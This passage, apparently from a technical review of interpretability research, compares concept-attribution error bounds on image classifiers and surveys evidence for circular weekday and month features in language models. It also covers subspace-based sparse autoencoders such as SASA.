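If an MCD explanation omits the remainder, the gap is r^⊥ = w·φ^⊥, which the general bound limits to |w||φ^⊥|. The completeness score η gives a tighter bound. Since φ^⊥ is orthogonal to every concept, only the part of w in the remainder affects the gap. That part has length √(1 − η)|w|, so the gap is at most √(1 − η)|w||φ^⊥|. At η = 0.5, the level Vielhaben and colleagues used in their main comparison, this is only 29% below the general bound. A small gap would then have to come mostly from a short φ^⊥, whose length depends on the image.

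A method can rank concepts perfectly and still give scores with the wrong sum. RISE multiplies the concepts' coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1 and averages the prediction over the cases in which concept i keeps its full value. With a linear head, this ranks concepts in the same order as their contributions, which is the best order for the deletion test. But for contributions of 4 and 3 and a bias of zero, its scores are 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 and 3 + 2 = 5, which add up to 10.5 instead of 7. (The appendix by Fel and colleagues also gives integrated gradients as half of each contribution, which would make the sum 3.5. That is a slip, since the average slope of a linear function is its full weight.)

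### A nonlinear head

The simplest head for which the rules disagree is γ = v₁v₂, which is nonzero only when both concepts are present. At v = (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the baseline is 0.

| Method | v₁ | v₂ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The product is zero when only one concept is present, so insertion gives each concept a score of zero. Removing either concept reduces the prediction to zero, so occlusion attributes the whole prediction to each. Gradient-times-input gives the same scores as occlusion because the slopes at (1, 1) are both 1.

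Shapley values are attributions that do sum to the prediction. They average a concept's contribution over all the orders in which the concepts can be added. Insertion measures the contribution when the concept is added first, and occlusion measures it when the concept is added last, so with two concepts the Shapley value is the average of insertion and occlusion. With more concepts, the positions in between also count, and an exact calculation needs the prediction for every subset of concepts. The number of subsets grows from 32 for five concepts to more than 10¹⁵ for 50. Averaging over a random sample of orderings takes much less computation, and the attributions still sum exactly to the prediction.

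However, Shapley values computed from γ restore the sum only for the reconstructed model. Suppose the original head is φ₁φ₂ + φ₃ and the two concepts cover only the first two channels. For φ = (1, 1, 0.3), the prediction is 1.3, but the Shapley values still add up to 1. The missing 0.3 is output error, which no way of dividing up γ can recover. The two errors can also cancel, as they do for φ = (1, 1, 1), where the prediction and the sum of the occlusion scores are both 2.

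Kůr and colleagues bound the additivity error using the curvature of γ. Suppose the gradient of γ changes between any two points by at most M times the distance between them. The linear approximation to γ at a point is then off by at most M/2 times the squared distance from that point. For insertion, the argument uses the linear approximation at zero.

1. It misses the full prediction γ(v) by at most ½M|v|².
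2. It misses the score of concept i by at most ½M|v_i|². The squared lengths of the v_i add up to |v|², so the scores together are off by at most another ½M|v|².

The approximation is affine, so its scores add up exactly. The additivity error for one input is therefore at most M|v|². The other two rules give the same bound, with the slopes taken at v instead of zero.

For γ = v₁v₂, the slopes are (v₂, v₁), which change as far as v does, so M = 1. Since |v|² = 2, the bound on the error is 2, while the actual error is 1 for all three rules. For gradient-times-input, the second step adds nothing because the scores already use the slopes of the approximation. The bound could therefore be half as large for that rule, which would make it equal to the actual error in this example.

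### The bounds on a ResNet-50

Kůr and colleagues tested the bounds on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In each of three runs, they drew 25,000 validation images, fitted the concepts on half and measured all errors on the other half. They used PCA, NMF, k-means, a sparse autoencoder and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder, each with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. They cut the network either after the last residual stage, where there are 49 feature vectors per image, or after average pooling, at the penultimate layer. The head is affine after either cut, so they could calculate L exactly.

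| | After the last residual stage | Penultimate layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output error divided by its bound | 0.09–0.11 | 0.25–0.27 |
| Part due to the error's direction | 0.25–0.27 | 0.25–0.27 |
| Part due to averaging over locations | 0.37–0.40 | 1 |

In each column, the first ratio is the product of the other two. L describes the direction to which the 1,000 logits are most sensitive, but most of the reconstruction error lies in other directions. After the last residual stage, errors at different locations also partly cancel when the head averages them. If the errors had a mean of zero and were independent across the 49 locations, the last ratio would be 1/7, about 0.14, so the cancellation is far from complete.

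The ratios hardly depend on the method or the number of concepts, so at either layer, reconstruction error predicts output error well for these methods, even though the bound overstates the output error by a factor of four to eleven. This may not hold for methods such as *FACE*, which train for the output directly.

Kůr and colleagues also looked for functions that recover the outputs better than the original decoder and head do. The best ones reduced the error by only about 9%, so most of the information these concept sets lose is probably missing from the representations, although a more flexible function might recover some of it.

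The attributions explained the logit of the predicted class. With the four affine decoders, the additivity error was below 0.00002 for all three rules, which is rounding error, but the output error was about 6. Raising one logit by 6 while the others stay the same multiplies the odds of that class by about 400, so the scores can add up to a prediction very different from the original. The test is hard for these methods because at most 50 concepts had to serve all 1,000 classes, whereas ICE fits a separate set for each class.

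With the nonlinear decoder, the rules no longer give the same results. The table shows the additivity errors at the penultimate layer, with the combined bound on the attribution error in the last column.

| Concepts | Insertion | Occlusion | Gradient-times-input | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 2,593 |
| 25 | 1.70 | 3.32 | 0.13 | 1,909 |
| 50 | 2.40 | 4.46 | 0.09 | 1,726 |

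The bound is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the actual attribution error, so it is too loose to be a useful guarantee in practice. Using more concepts lowered the output error but raised the additivity error of insertion and occlusion, so the attribution error of insertion stayed almost constant. The attribution error of occlusion fell below the output error because the output and additivity errors partly cancelled.

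The curvature bound may not apply to this decoder, which has a ReLU after its hidden layer. Kinks are a problem here, as they are for Taimeskhanov and Garreau's bound, because no finite M exists if the concept representations cross one. Kůr and colleagues estimate M from pairs of nearby points, and the estimate depends on how close together the points are. Most heads at earlier layers also contain ReLUs, so the curvature bound has no clear use in the networks where it is needed.

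The ReLU may also explain why gradient-times-input did so well. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the input doubles the output, and the gradient-times-input scores always add up exactly to the prediction. For the product v₁v₂, doubling the input quadruples the output, and the scores add up to twice the prediction. The small errors in the table are therefore probably due to this decoder, not to a general advantage of gradient-times-input.

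### Exact sums from arbitrary concepts

These guarantees hold whether or not the concepts are meaningful. MCD's completeness relation already held for arbitrary independent subspaces, and the other measures in this framework are no stricter. If the head is affine, any independent subspaces that together span the feature space give zero reconstruction, output, model completeness and attribution errors.

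Kůr and colleagues accept this and leave the meaning of concepts to separate evaluation. Yeh and colleagues suggest that if concepts score high but make no sense to people, the network may be basing its decisions on things that are hard to explain. The concepts may also contain everything the network uses but divide it in the wrong places.

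## Weekdays in language models

MCD's concepts had 44 dimensions on average, but the tests on image classifiers gave little reason to think that the dimensions within a concept belonged together. The best-known evidence that a single concept can need more than one dimension comes from language models. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that the models represent the seven days of the week in calendar order around a circle, which takes two dimensions.

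A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes one feature vector per token. Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to some of the possible inputs, and they call the feature "active" on those inputs. For example, a feature that gives every place name its latitude and longitude is two-dimensional.

### When a feature is irreducible

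Any two unrelated one-dimensional features can be combined into a two-dimensional one, so the definition of a multi-dimensional feature has to exclude such pairs. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups that are either separable or a mixture.

They are separable if they are statistically independent:

p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b).

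Latitude and longitude are roughly separable. The rotation matters because it can reveal independence that the original coordinates hide. Suppose a feature (a, b) has four equally likely values, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Its coordinates are dependent, since b must be 0 whenever a is 1. Rotating the points by 45° moves them to (±0.71, ±0.71), where the two coordinates are independent, like separate coin tosses. Four seasons evenly spaced around a circle would therefore be separable.

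The coordinates form a mixture if

p(a, b) = w · p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w) · p₂(a, b), with 0 < w < 1.

Here δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0, so a share w of the inputs lies on a lower-dimensional slice of the space. The two terms never overlap, so the rest of the inputs lie off that slice. Engels and colleagues give the example of dog breeds that each have their own axis. A text about poodles has the value (a, 0) and a text about beagles has the value (0, b), so the two axes are better treated as two features.

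A feature is irreducible if no combination of rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. A circle with points spread evenly around it is one example. It looks the same after any rotation, so its coordinates always depend on each other and it cannot be made separable. It also cannot be made a mixture, because no line contains more than two of its points.

Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, where zero means independence. (Confusingly, a high index means that the feature is hard to separate.) The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a line:

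M_ε(f) = max over v and c of P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²]).

With ε = 0.1, the band extends on each side of the line by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from it. A good candidate for an irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. Both indices describe only how the activations are distributed, so showing that a model uses the feature requires a separate experiment.

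### Circles in the dictionaries

Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries consist of single directions. Two directions could span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active for most points. The sparsity penalty is lower if many directions are spread around the circle and a few nearby ones reconstruct each point. Neighbouring directions then have a high cosine similarity, so a clustering algorithm can find them.

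1. Cluster the dictionary's directions by cosine similarity.
2. For each cluster, rebuild the feature vectors from that cluster's entries alone, and skip inputs that activate none of them.
3. Project the results onto pairs of PCA axes, then inspect the plots or compute the two scores.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" groups about 25,000 directions at layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and examines roughly half of the clusters. Three show clear circles, for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century. When all 1,000 clusters are ranked by the separability index times one minus the mixture index, the days come 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. Combining the scores differently moves the months to 105th. The circles usually appear in the second and third PCA axes. The first axis measures intensity, so the whole shape is closer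 to a cone.

The 65,536 directions in the dictionary for layer 8 of Mistral 7B formed about 2,700 clusters. Engels and colleagues inspected around 2,000 of these and found the days and months again, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses most of them. The search is therefore good evidence that irreducible features exist, but only weak evidence that they are common.

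Anyone who searches enough plots will eventually find a circle. Simon (2026), in *How to win a beer with high-dimensional statistics*, bet a colleague that he could find ten unrelated words whose embeddings form one. A vocabulary of 25,000 words has about 3 × 10³⁷ sets of ten, and an iterative search worked well. Such a search could explain circles in unfamiliar clusters, but not the calendar circles, because the calendar fixes both the words and their order. The calendar order is one of 360 possible orders for seven points on a circle, ignoring the starting point and direction, and one of about 20 million for twelve.

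Word statistics alone can explain the circles. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observed that the probability of two months occurring together in text depends only on the time between them, and they proved that this symmetry produces the circle in word embedding models. The presence of a circle therefore doesn't show that a model calculates with it, or that the points between two months mean anything.

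### Moving a day around the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The table shows how many answers were correct.

| Model | Days (49 prompts) | Months (144 prompts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circular representations but does no better at the arithmetic than guessing, which would give about 7 correct answers out of 49 for weekdays and 12 out of 144 for months. In the other two models, Engels and colleagues changed the network's internal representation of the day.

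1. Reduce the feature vectors at the day's token to their five main PCA axes, and fit a linear map that sends day number α to the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)) on a circle.
2. For a prompt about one day, set the circle coordinates to the point of another day.
3. Replace everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts, so that no other trace of the original day can influence the answer.
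4. Run the remaining layers and compare the logit of the original answer with that of the answer for the new day.

They did this 294 times for days and 1,584 times for months. In early layers, the change had almost the same effect as replacing the entire feature vector with one from a prompt about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the logit for the new weekday answer was on average 2.58 higher than the logit for the old one, or odds of about 13 to 1. With the plane from the autoencoder's cluster, the difference was 2.01.

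The autoencoder's plane also carried over better to other layers. When the layer-8 planes were used at layer 6, the new answer led by 2.32 logits with the autoencoder's plane and didn't lead at all with the fitted one. This matters because the autoencoder was trained on general text, so its plane wasn't tailored to these prompts.

Engels and colleagues also tried points inside and outside the circle and concluded that Mistral 7B encodes the day in the angle. Because of the third step, the experiments show that the plane is enough to determine the answer, but not that the model normally relies on the plane alone.

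They went further and called the circles the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, which would suggest that the model adds two days to Monday by moving two places around the circle. But Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converts 14 into February.

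The evidence comes from copying part of the model's internal state from one prompt to another. Copying the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Copying from month questions into addition prompts produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, do most of the adding. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

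The weekday circle exists in Llama-3.1-8B at the token that names the day. At the last token, where the model computes the answer, a circle of days appears reliably only around layers 22 to 25, after the addition. So the circle may supply the input to the calculation without being what the model calculates with. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model, and Mistral 7B may work differently.

This result weakens the case for multi-dimensional features less than it may seem to, because the model's general-purpose arithmetic also uses two-dimensional features. The addition neurons store the sum as its position on several circles, including ones that repeat every 5 and every 10, and each of those two circles needs both a sine and a cosine coordinate.

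### A ring or seven spokes?

If the circle is continuous, a point between Monday and Tuesday should represent an intermediate time. Engels and colleagues reported some evidence of this in layer 30 of Mistral 7B, where phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the representation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven days at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the model's activations along the curve, the answer probabilities shifted smoothly from each day to the next. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two days, the probabilities jumped between days that are not neighbours. Distances along the curve correlated at 0.99 with distances between the model's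 natural output distributions, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances.

But the data determine only seven points of such a curve, and the arcs between them are interpolated. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the models use these arcs in *Spokes, Not a Ring*.

They fitted the same kind of curve at layer 2 and measured how much small changes there affected layer 28. The sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day. Equal steps along the curve therefore changed the output little near a day and a lot between days. The minima also extended towards and away from the centre of the circle, which gives the paper its title. The table shows how many times more sensitive the models were between days than at them.

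| Model | Steps along the circle | Steps along the radius | Average over all directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.01 |

Steering at layer 28 was much smoother, which agrees with Wurgaft and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues explain that few layers remain after this layer to amplify the differences between positions on the curve.

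Gupta and colleagues removed the weekday names from the output distribution to test whether the staircase only reflects the days having seven separate names. The effect became smaller, but the seven peaks remained.

The meaning of low sensitivity is less clear. Earlier work found low sensitivity around activations that models normally produce, so Gupta and colleagues take high sensitivity on the arcs as a sign that the model rarely produces activations there. They acknowledge that this link isn't fully understood. They also didn't run the test on a concept known to be continuous, such as colour, so we don't know how even sensitivity would be around a true ring.

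### Looking for something between the days

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the arcs represent the time of day, the most natural candidate, using sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 clock times. Early times moved the representation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all of the variation between clock times (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the weekdays.

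They then tested whether the small shifts affect the model's predictions, using prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day's representation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. Moving it the same distance in the direction that separates late from early times, with that direction's component along the circle removed, changed the predicted time by one to two hours. This is strong evidence that the model represents the time of day somewhere other than the circle.

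Another candidate is uncertainty between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Most representations of such sentences stayed close to one day's spoke, rather than falling between the two days as they should on a continuous ring, and moved inwards by 21 to 27% when the sentence favoured neither day. This result is clear only for days two or three places apart, because the spokes of neighbouring days are too close together to distinguish well. Gupta and colleagues took these measurements at the end of the sentence, but they found that in natural text the day is hard to recover from tokens after its name.

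Finally, they collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. They used about a third to find the plane and analysed the rest. At first, the representations seemed to fill the arcs between the days. The typical scatter within a day was 0.65 times the radius of the ring, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. They then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six, and found that all seven representations shifted together from one excerpt to the next. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 and left seven separate clusters. The surrounding text therefore shifts all seven days together within the plane but hardly rotates them.

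These tests cover only tokens that name one of the seven days. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B, "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. So at least some arcs contain something meaningful, though "weekend" may just be an eighth discrete state. A useful further test would be whether the sensitivity also has a minimum at "weekend".

Gupta and colleagues thank Engels and Michaud for comments on a draft, but no published reply seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

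### One plane or seven directions?

The challenge weakens the claim that the circle represents a continuous quantity, but it doesn't show that one dimension is enough, since seven points around a circle still span a plane.

Seven exact points on a circle create a problem for the definition of an irreducible feature. They are not separable, because independent coordinates would make them form a complete rectangular grid, and such a grid has at most four points if they all lie on one circle. But a line through any two of the seven contains 2/7 of the probability, so under the strict definition they are a mixture, and therefore reducible. With ε = 0.1, the mixture index is only slightly higher for seven equally likely points (0.29) than for an evenly filled circle (0.22). Engels and colleagues write that their definition doesn't require continuity, which is true of the separability and mixture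 indices but apparently not of the strict definition behind them.

Seven discrete points in a plane have two possible interpretations. The model may have one two-dimensional feature whose angle encodes the day. Later layers would then use the whole plane, including the fact that Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. Alternatively, the model may have seven one-dimensional features, one per day, which share a plane to save space. A token rarely names two days at once, so these features would hardly interfere. Elhage and colleagues' toy model stored five features as the corners of a pentagon for the same reason. The calendar order fits this second interpretation too, because the word statistics that Karkada and colleagues describe could also put seven separate directions in order.

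A plane has room for a separate detector for each of the seven days. If the days are evenly spaced around a circle, a neuron whose input weights point in Monday's direction receives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative values for the other four days. With a threshold of 0.7, it responds only to Monday. Setting the angle to a new day would change the answer under either interpretation, so the experiments of Engels and colleagues can't distinguish between the two.

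A more informative experiment would check whether most neurons that read the plane respond to a single day or vary gradually with the angle. Another would use six of the days to fit a rule for how later layers transform the plane, then test the rule on the seventh. The rule should hold for the seventh day if the model treats the plane as a unit, but it might not if each day has its own feature.

The existing evidence is mixed. The staircase is consistent with seven separate states. So is the arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B, which only requires the model to look up a number for each day. But if the model added up separate features, a sentence evenly split between two days should produce their average, which lies midway between the two spokes. Gupta and colleagues usually found representations near one spoke or the other. The model may represent only one of the days in such sentences, in which case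 this test provides little evidence about how it would combine two.

None of these studies tests whether attributions sum to an output, but the choice between the two interpretations would affect how to divide an output among concepts. A vector in the plane can't be split uniquely among seven directions, just as MCD can't split one uniquely among the three lines. Monday's vector equals 0.8 times Tuesday's plus 0.8 times Sunday's, so an explanation could credit Monday's whole contribution to those two days. Treating the plane as one concept avoids this, but the explanation must then also report the angle to identify the day.

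## Sparse autoencoders that learn subspaces

A standard sparse autoencoder can't represent the weekday plane as one concept, because each entry in its dictionary is a single direction. It tends to cover the circle with many similar directions, which is known as feature splitting. This is why Engels and colleagues had to cluster dictionary entries to find the circle. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) works out when feature splitting is unavoidable and proposes SASA, an autoencoder whose dictionary entries are subspaces.

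### How many directions a feature needs

Suppose a feature can take any value on a circle of radius t, and the autoencoder may use only one direction per input. It then replaces each point with the nearest point on one of N lines through the origin. If the lines are evenly spaced, the worst point is 90°/N from its nearest line, at a distance of t·sin(90°/N). Keeping the error below 10% of t takes 16 lines, and keeping it below 1% takes 158. (Most autoencoders allow only non-negative coefficients, so they would need about twice as many directions.)

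On a sphere, each line covers only two small caps at opposite ends. For a 10% error, the two caps make up about 1/200 of the surface, so at least 200 lines are needed to cover the sphere. For a 1% error, at least 20,000 are needed.

Far fewer directions are needed if two can be active per input, because any two directions span a plane, and N directions give N(N − 1)/2 planes. The points within a distance ε of one plane form a band that covers a share ε/t of the sphere of radius t. Keeping the error within 1% of the radius therefore takes at least 100 planes, and so at least 15 directions. If three directions can be active per input, a total of three is enough for any error tolerance, because they span the whole space.

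| Feature | Active directions per input | Directions needed for 10% error | For 1% error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle (d = 2) | 1 | 16 | 158 |
| Sphere (d = 3) | 1 | at least 200 | at least 20,000 |
| Sphere (d = 3) | 2 | at least 6 | at least 15 |
| Sphere (d = 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Dalili and Mahdavi prove the general version. If a feature fills part of a sphere of radius t in d dimensions, and only k < d directions can be active at once, then

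N ≥ C · (t/ε)^((d−k)/k),

where C doesn't depend on ε. The exponent is 1 for the circle with k = 1, 2 for the sphere with k = 1, and ½ for the sphere with k = 2. The proof counts areas in the same way as above.

1. N directions have at most kN^k subsets with up to k members.
2. The span of one subset comes within ε of at most a constant times (ε/t)^(d−k) of the sphere.
3. The subsets together must cover the feature, so N^k is at least a constant times (t/ε)^(d−k). The k-th root gives the bound.

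Once k reaches d, a basis of d directions rebuilds every point exactly and nothing forces the feature to split.

The theorem assumes that the feature fills a solid patch of the sphere. The weekdays don't, because they are only seven points, and seven directions, one per day, reconstruct them with no error. The three-dimensional helix that Dalili and Mahdavi use as an example of splitting doesn't fill a patch either. Its directions trace a curve on the sphere, so the number of lines grows like t/ε rather than (t/ε)².

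The limit k also applies to each feature, while a typical autoencoder activates dozens or hundreds of directions per token, so whether the theorem matters in practice depends on how many features have to share those directions. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on artificial activations, each the sum of four features with up to 16 dimensions. They used a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the largest coefficients, with 64 active directions per input. It used 2.0 directions for one-dimensional features, 8.1 for four-dimensional ones and 31.8 for 16-dimensional ones, or about two per dimension. This is expected if each axis needs separate directions for positive and negative values.

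With only 32 active directions, the count for 16-dimensional features jumped to 646.8, and the autoencoder explained 47.1% of their variance, down from 92.6%. The counts for features of up to 12 dimensions stayed the same or fell. So the autoencoder found compact sets of directions until it ran out of active directions.

### Why an ℓ₁ penalty favours extra directions

Training can encourage splitting even when the budget is large enough. An ℓ₁ penalty grows with the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, so adding a direction that points straight at the input lowers it. For example, rebuilding (3, 3) exactly from the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) takes coefficients that add up to 6, while a unit vector along the diagonal needs a single coefficient of about 4.24.

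The autoencoder minimises half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients. If λ = 1, the best coefficients for the two axes are 2 and 2, which leave an error of (1, 1) and give a loss of 1 + 4 = 5. The diagonal direction alone gives a loss of 0.5 + 3.24 = 3.74.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this happens for any orthonormal basis of two or more vectors, if the inputs are spread evenly over the sphere and λ is below t/√d. When all coefficients are non-zero, the penalty shrinks each of them by λ, which leaves an error of ±λ along every axis. Suppose a new unit direction has coordinates c with the same signs as that error. Its dot product with the error is λ‖c‖₁, where ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. This sum exceeds 1 unless the direction is one of the axes. A small coefficient α on the new direction therefore lowers the error term by about αλ‖c‖₁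 and raises the penalty by only αλ. The coefficient can stay at zero for inputs where the direction doesn't help, so the average loss falls.

This proof doesn't cover TopK autoencoders, which don't penalise the size of coefficients. For a single feature with k ≥ d, a basis already gives zero error, so an extra direction can't reduce it. But when many features share the k active latents, reconstructing a point with one direction instead of two frees a latent for another feature. TopK training might therefore also favour splitting, though nobody seems to have proved it.

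Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show that a compact solution is possible in principle. If the dictionary contains k directions that span the feature's subspace, and the cosine between any two directions in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1), an idealised decoder will use those k directions for the whole feature. For a plane, the limit is 1/3. Trained autoencoders mostly showed what Bhalla and colleagues call dilution, in which many redundant directions are active at once, some of them specific to one region of the feature and others not. They also found that similarity between directions isn't always enough to identify the ones that belong together, so the clustering that revealed the weekday circle may have missed other features.

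### A subspace for each dictionary entry

SASA makes three changes to the standard design.

1. Each of its K dictionary entries is a group of r directions. Group k has an encoder E_k, which turns φ into r coefficients, and a decoder D_k, which turns them back into a vector.
2. For each input, only the s groups with the longest lists of coefficients stay active. Within an active group, all r coefficients can be non-zero at no extra cost.
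3. The training objective adds a penalty on the nuclear norm of D_kE_k, which is the sum of this matrix's singular values. It encourages a group to use no more dimensions than it needs.

The objective is the average of |φ − Σ D_kE_kφ|², where the sum runs over the active groups, plus λ times the sum of the nuclear norms. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, every solution that minimizes this objective sends almost all inputs to the same group, provided that there is one active group, it is wide enough, and λ is small enough. They haven't extended this to inputs that contain several features.

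The penalty is a rather weak guide to a feature's dimension. In a test with known subspaces, groups representing one-dimensional features had an average effective rank of 7.1 without the penalty and 4.2 with it, still far above 1. For eight-dimensional features, the rank fell only from 8.1 to 7.9.

### SASA on GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three standard autoencoders at layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Each had 24,576 directions, was trained on 300 million tokens and used about 120 active coefficients per token. SASA's directions were divided into 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active for each token.

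They were mainly interested in absorption, a failure in which the entries that usually represent a property are inactive on some inputs because another entry represents it. For example, an entry for words that begin with L might be inactive on "lion" if the entry for "lion" already contains that information. The first-letter benchmark measures absorption for the letters of the alphabet, and they added a version for ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, colours and countries. The CE score measures how well the language model predicts text with the rebuilt activations, where 100% matches the original model and 0% matches setting the activations to zero. The last column shows how well a language model can predict when an entry is active from a description it wrote of that entry.

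| Autoencoder | CE score | First-letter absorption | Family absorption | Accuracy of descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 99.6% | 21.7% | 52.7% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK | 99.7% | 25.3% | 55.2% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka | 99.6% | 37.5% | 46.4% | 88.4% |
| SASA | 98.7% | 11.3% | 23.9% | 83.2% |

SASA had much less absorption, but it lost about three times as much of the model's predictive performance and its groups were harder to describe. The first-letter result also depends on the setting, since SASA had the lowest average in only four of nine combinations of dictionary size and number of active coefficients.

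SASA's lead on the concept families was more consistent, but that test favors SASA because it compares a whole group of six directions with single directions. A fairer test measures how well a classifier can identify the member of a family, such as which weekday, from one SASA group or from up to six ordinary entries. SASA reached 86.2%, compared with 68.9% for the best alternative. When each method could use up to 24 directions, SASA reached 94.8% and the best alternative 86.7%, a narrower gap.

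All of these comparisons match the number of active coefficients. SASA does less well when reconstruction quality is matched instead. With 12,288 directions, it needs 240 active coefficients to reach the CE score that TopK reaches with 60.

| 12,288 directions | TopK, 60 active | SASA, 60 active | SASA, 240 active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CE score | 99.2% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| First-letter absorption | 11.0% | 15.9% | 14.8% |
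| Family absorption | 43.4% | 5.5% | 36.6% |
| Member prediction, up to 6 directions | 66.1% | 77.7% | 68.0% |
| Member prediction, up to 24 directions | 67.8% | 87.0% | 87.6% |

At equal reconstruction, most of SASA's advantage disappears. The difference in family absorption is within the variation between training runs, and TopK does better on first letters. SASA keeps a clear lead only in the last row, where Matryoshka, the best standard autoencoder with 60 active coefficients, reached 76.9%.

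### Months in Mistral 7B

At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with the autoencoder that Engels and colleagues used. Twelve of that autoencoder's entries dominated the representation of the months, compared with two SASA groups. Within the main SASA group, the average positions of the months formed a complete ring in calendar order. However, a dictionary with one entry per month would also use twelve entries, and this would be reasonable if the model has twelve separate features.

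Removing the component in that group's eight-dimensional subspace lowered the probability that the model would repeat a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the group's average vector for month names to an unrelated noun, at twice its normal strength, raised the probability of a month name from 5.6% to 78.7%. These results are good evidence that the model uses the subspace to represent months, but they don't test whether it uses the ring. Averaging over the months largely cancels their positions around the ring, and the experiment measured only whether the model named any month.

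SASA's first-letter absorption on Mistral was 25.9%, compared with 66.1% for the older autoencoder. The comparison wasn't matched, because the older autoencoder used an ℓ₁ penalty and had twice as many directions, twice as much training data and 285 active coefficients, compared with SASA's 80. SASA rebuilt the activations slightly better here, with a CE score of 95.1% against 94.1%.

A group can also be too broad. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six dimensions. By the standard Engels and colleagues use for dog breeds, this group may combine several features, much as MCD's clustering could merge wheels with asphalt.

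### Regions instead of global subspaces

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, also use subspaces, but give each one a location. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, describes the activations as a collection of overlapping clouds. Cloud k has a centre μ_k and a matrix W_k of ten directions along which its points vary. A feature vector from that cloud is

φ = μ_k + W_kz + noise,

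where z holds ten coordinates. For a new vector, the method computes the probability that each cloud produced it and weights the clouds accordingly. In practice, one cloud usually dominates. A cloud might cover film genres, for example, with its local directions separating fantasy from detective stories.

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 clouds on two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They then split activations into parts and measured what share of the parts' total length came from interpretable ones, which was 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for published sparse autoencoders. These figures are hard to compare because the mixtures have only two parts per activation, a centre and a local offset, and the two methods used different criteria for what counts as interpretable. If the centre is much longer than the offset, a good label for the centre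 is enough for a high score.

They also tested whether changing selected parts of the representation changes the model's answers as intended. On multiple-choice questions in Gemma, the mixture scored 80.2%, compared with 64.9% for a sparse autoencoder and 92.0% for the best supervised method. Using only the centres lowered the mixture's score to 39%, so the local directions matter for this task. For facts such as a city's country or continent, the centres alone did as well as the full mixture, and so did a single factor analyser with no division into regions. The mixtures in these tests were trained on the benchmark's own examples, which probably helped them against general-purpose autoencoders.

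Steering Gemma by moving activations towards a centre achieved roughly twice the median score of steering with sparse autoencoder directions, but that experiment didn't use the local subspaces.

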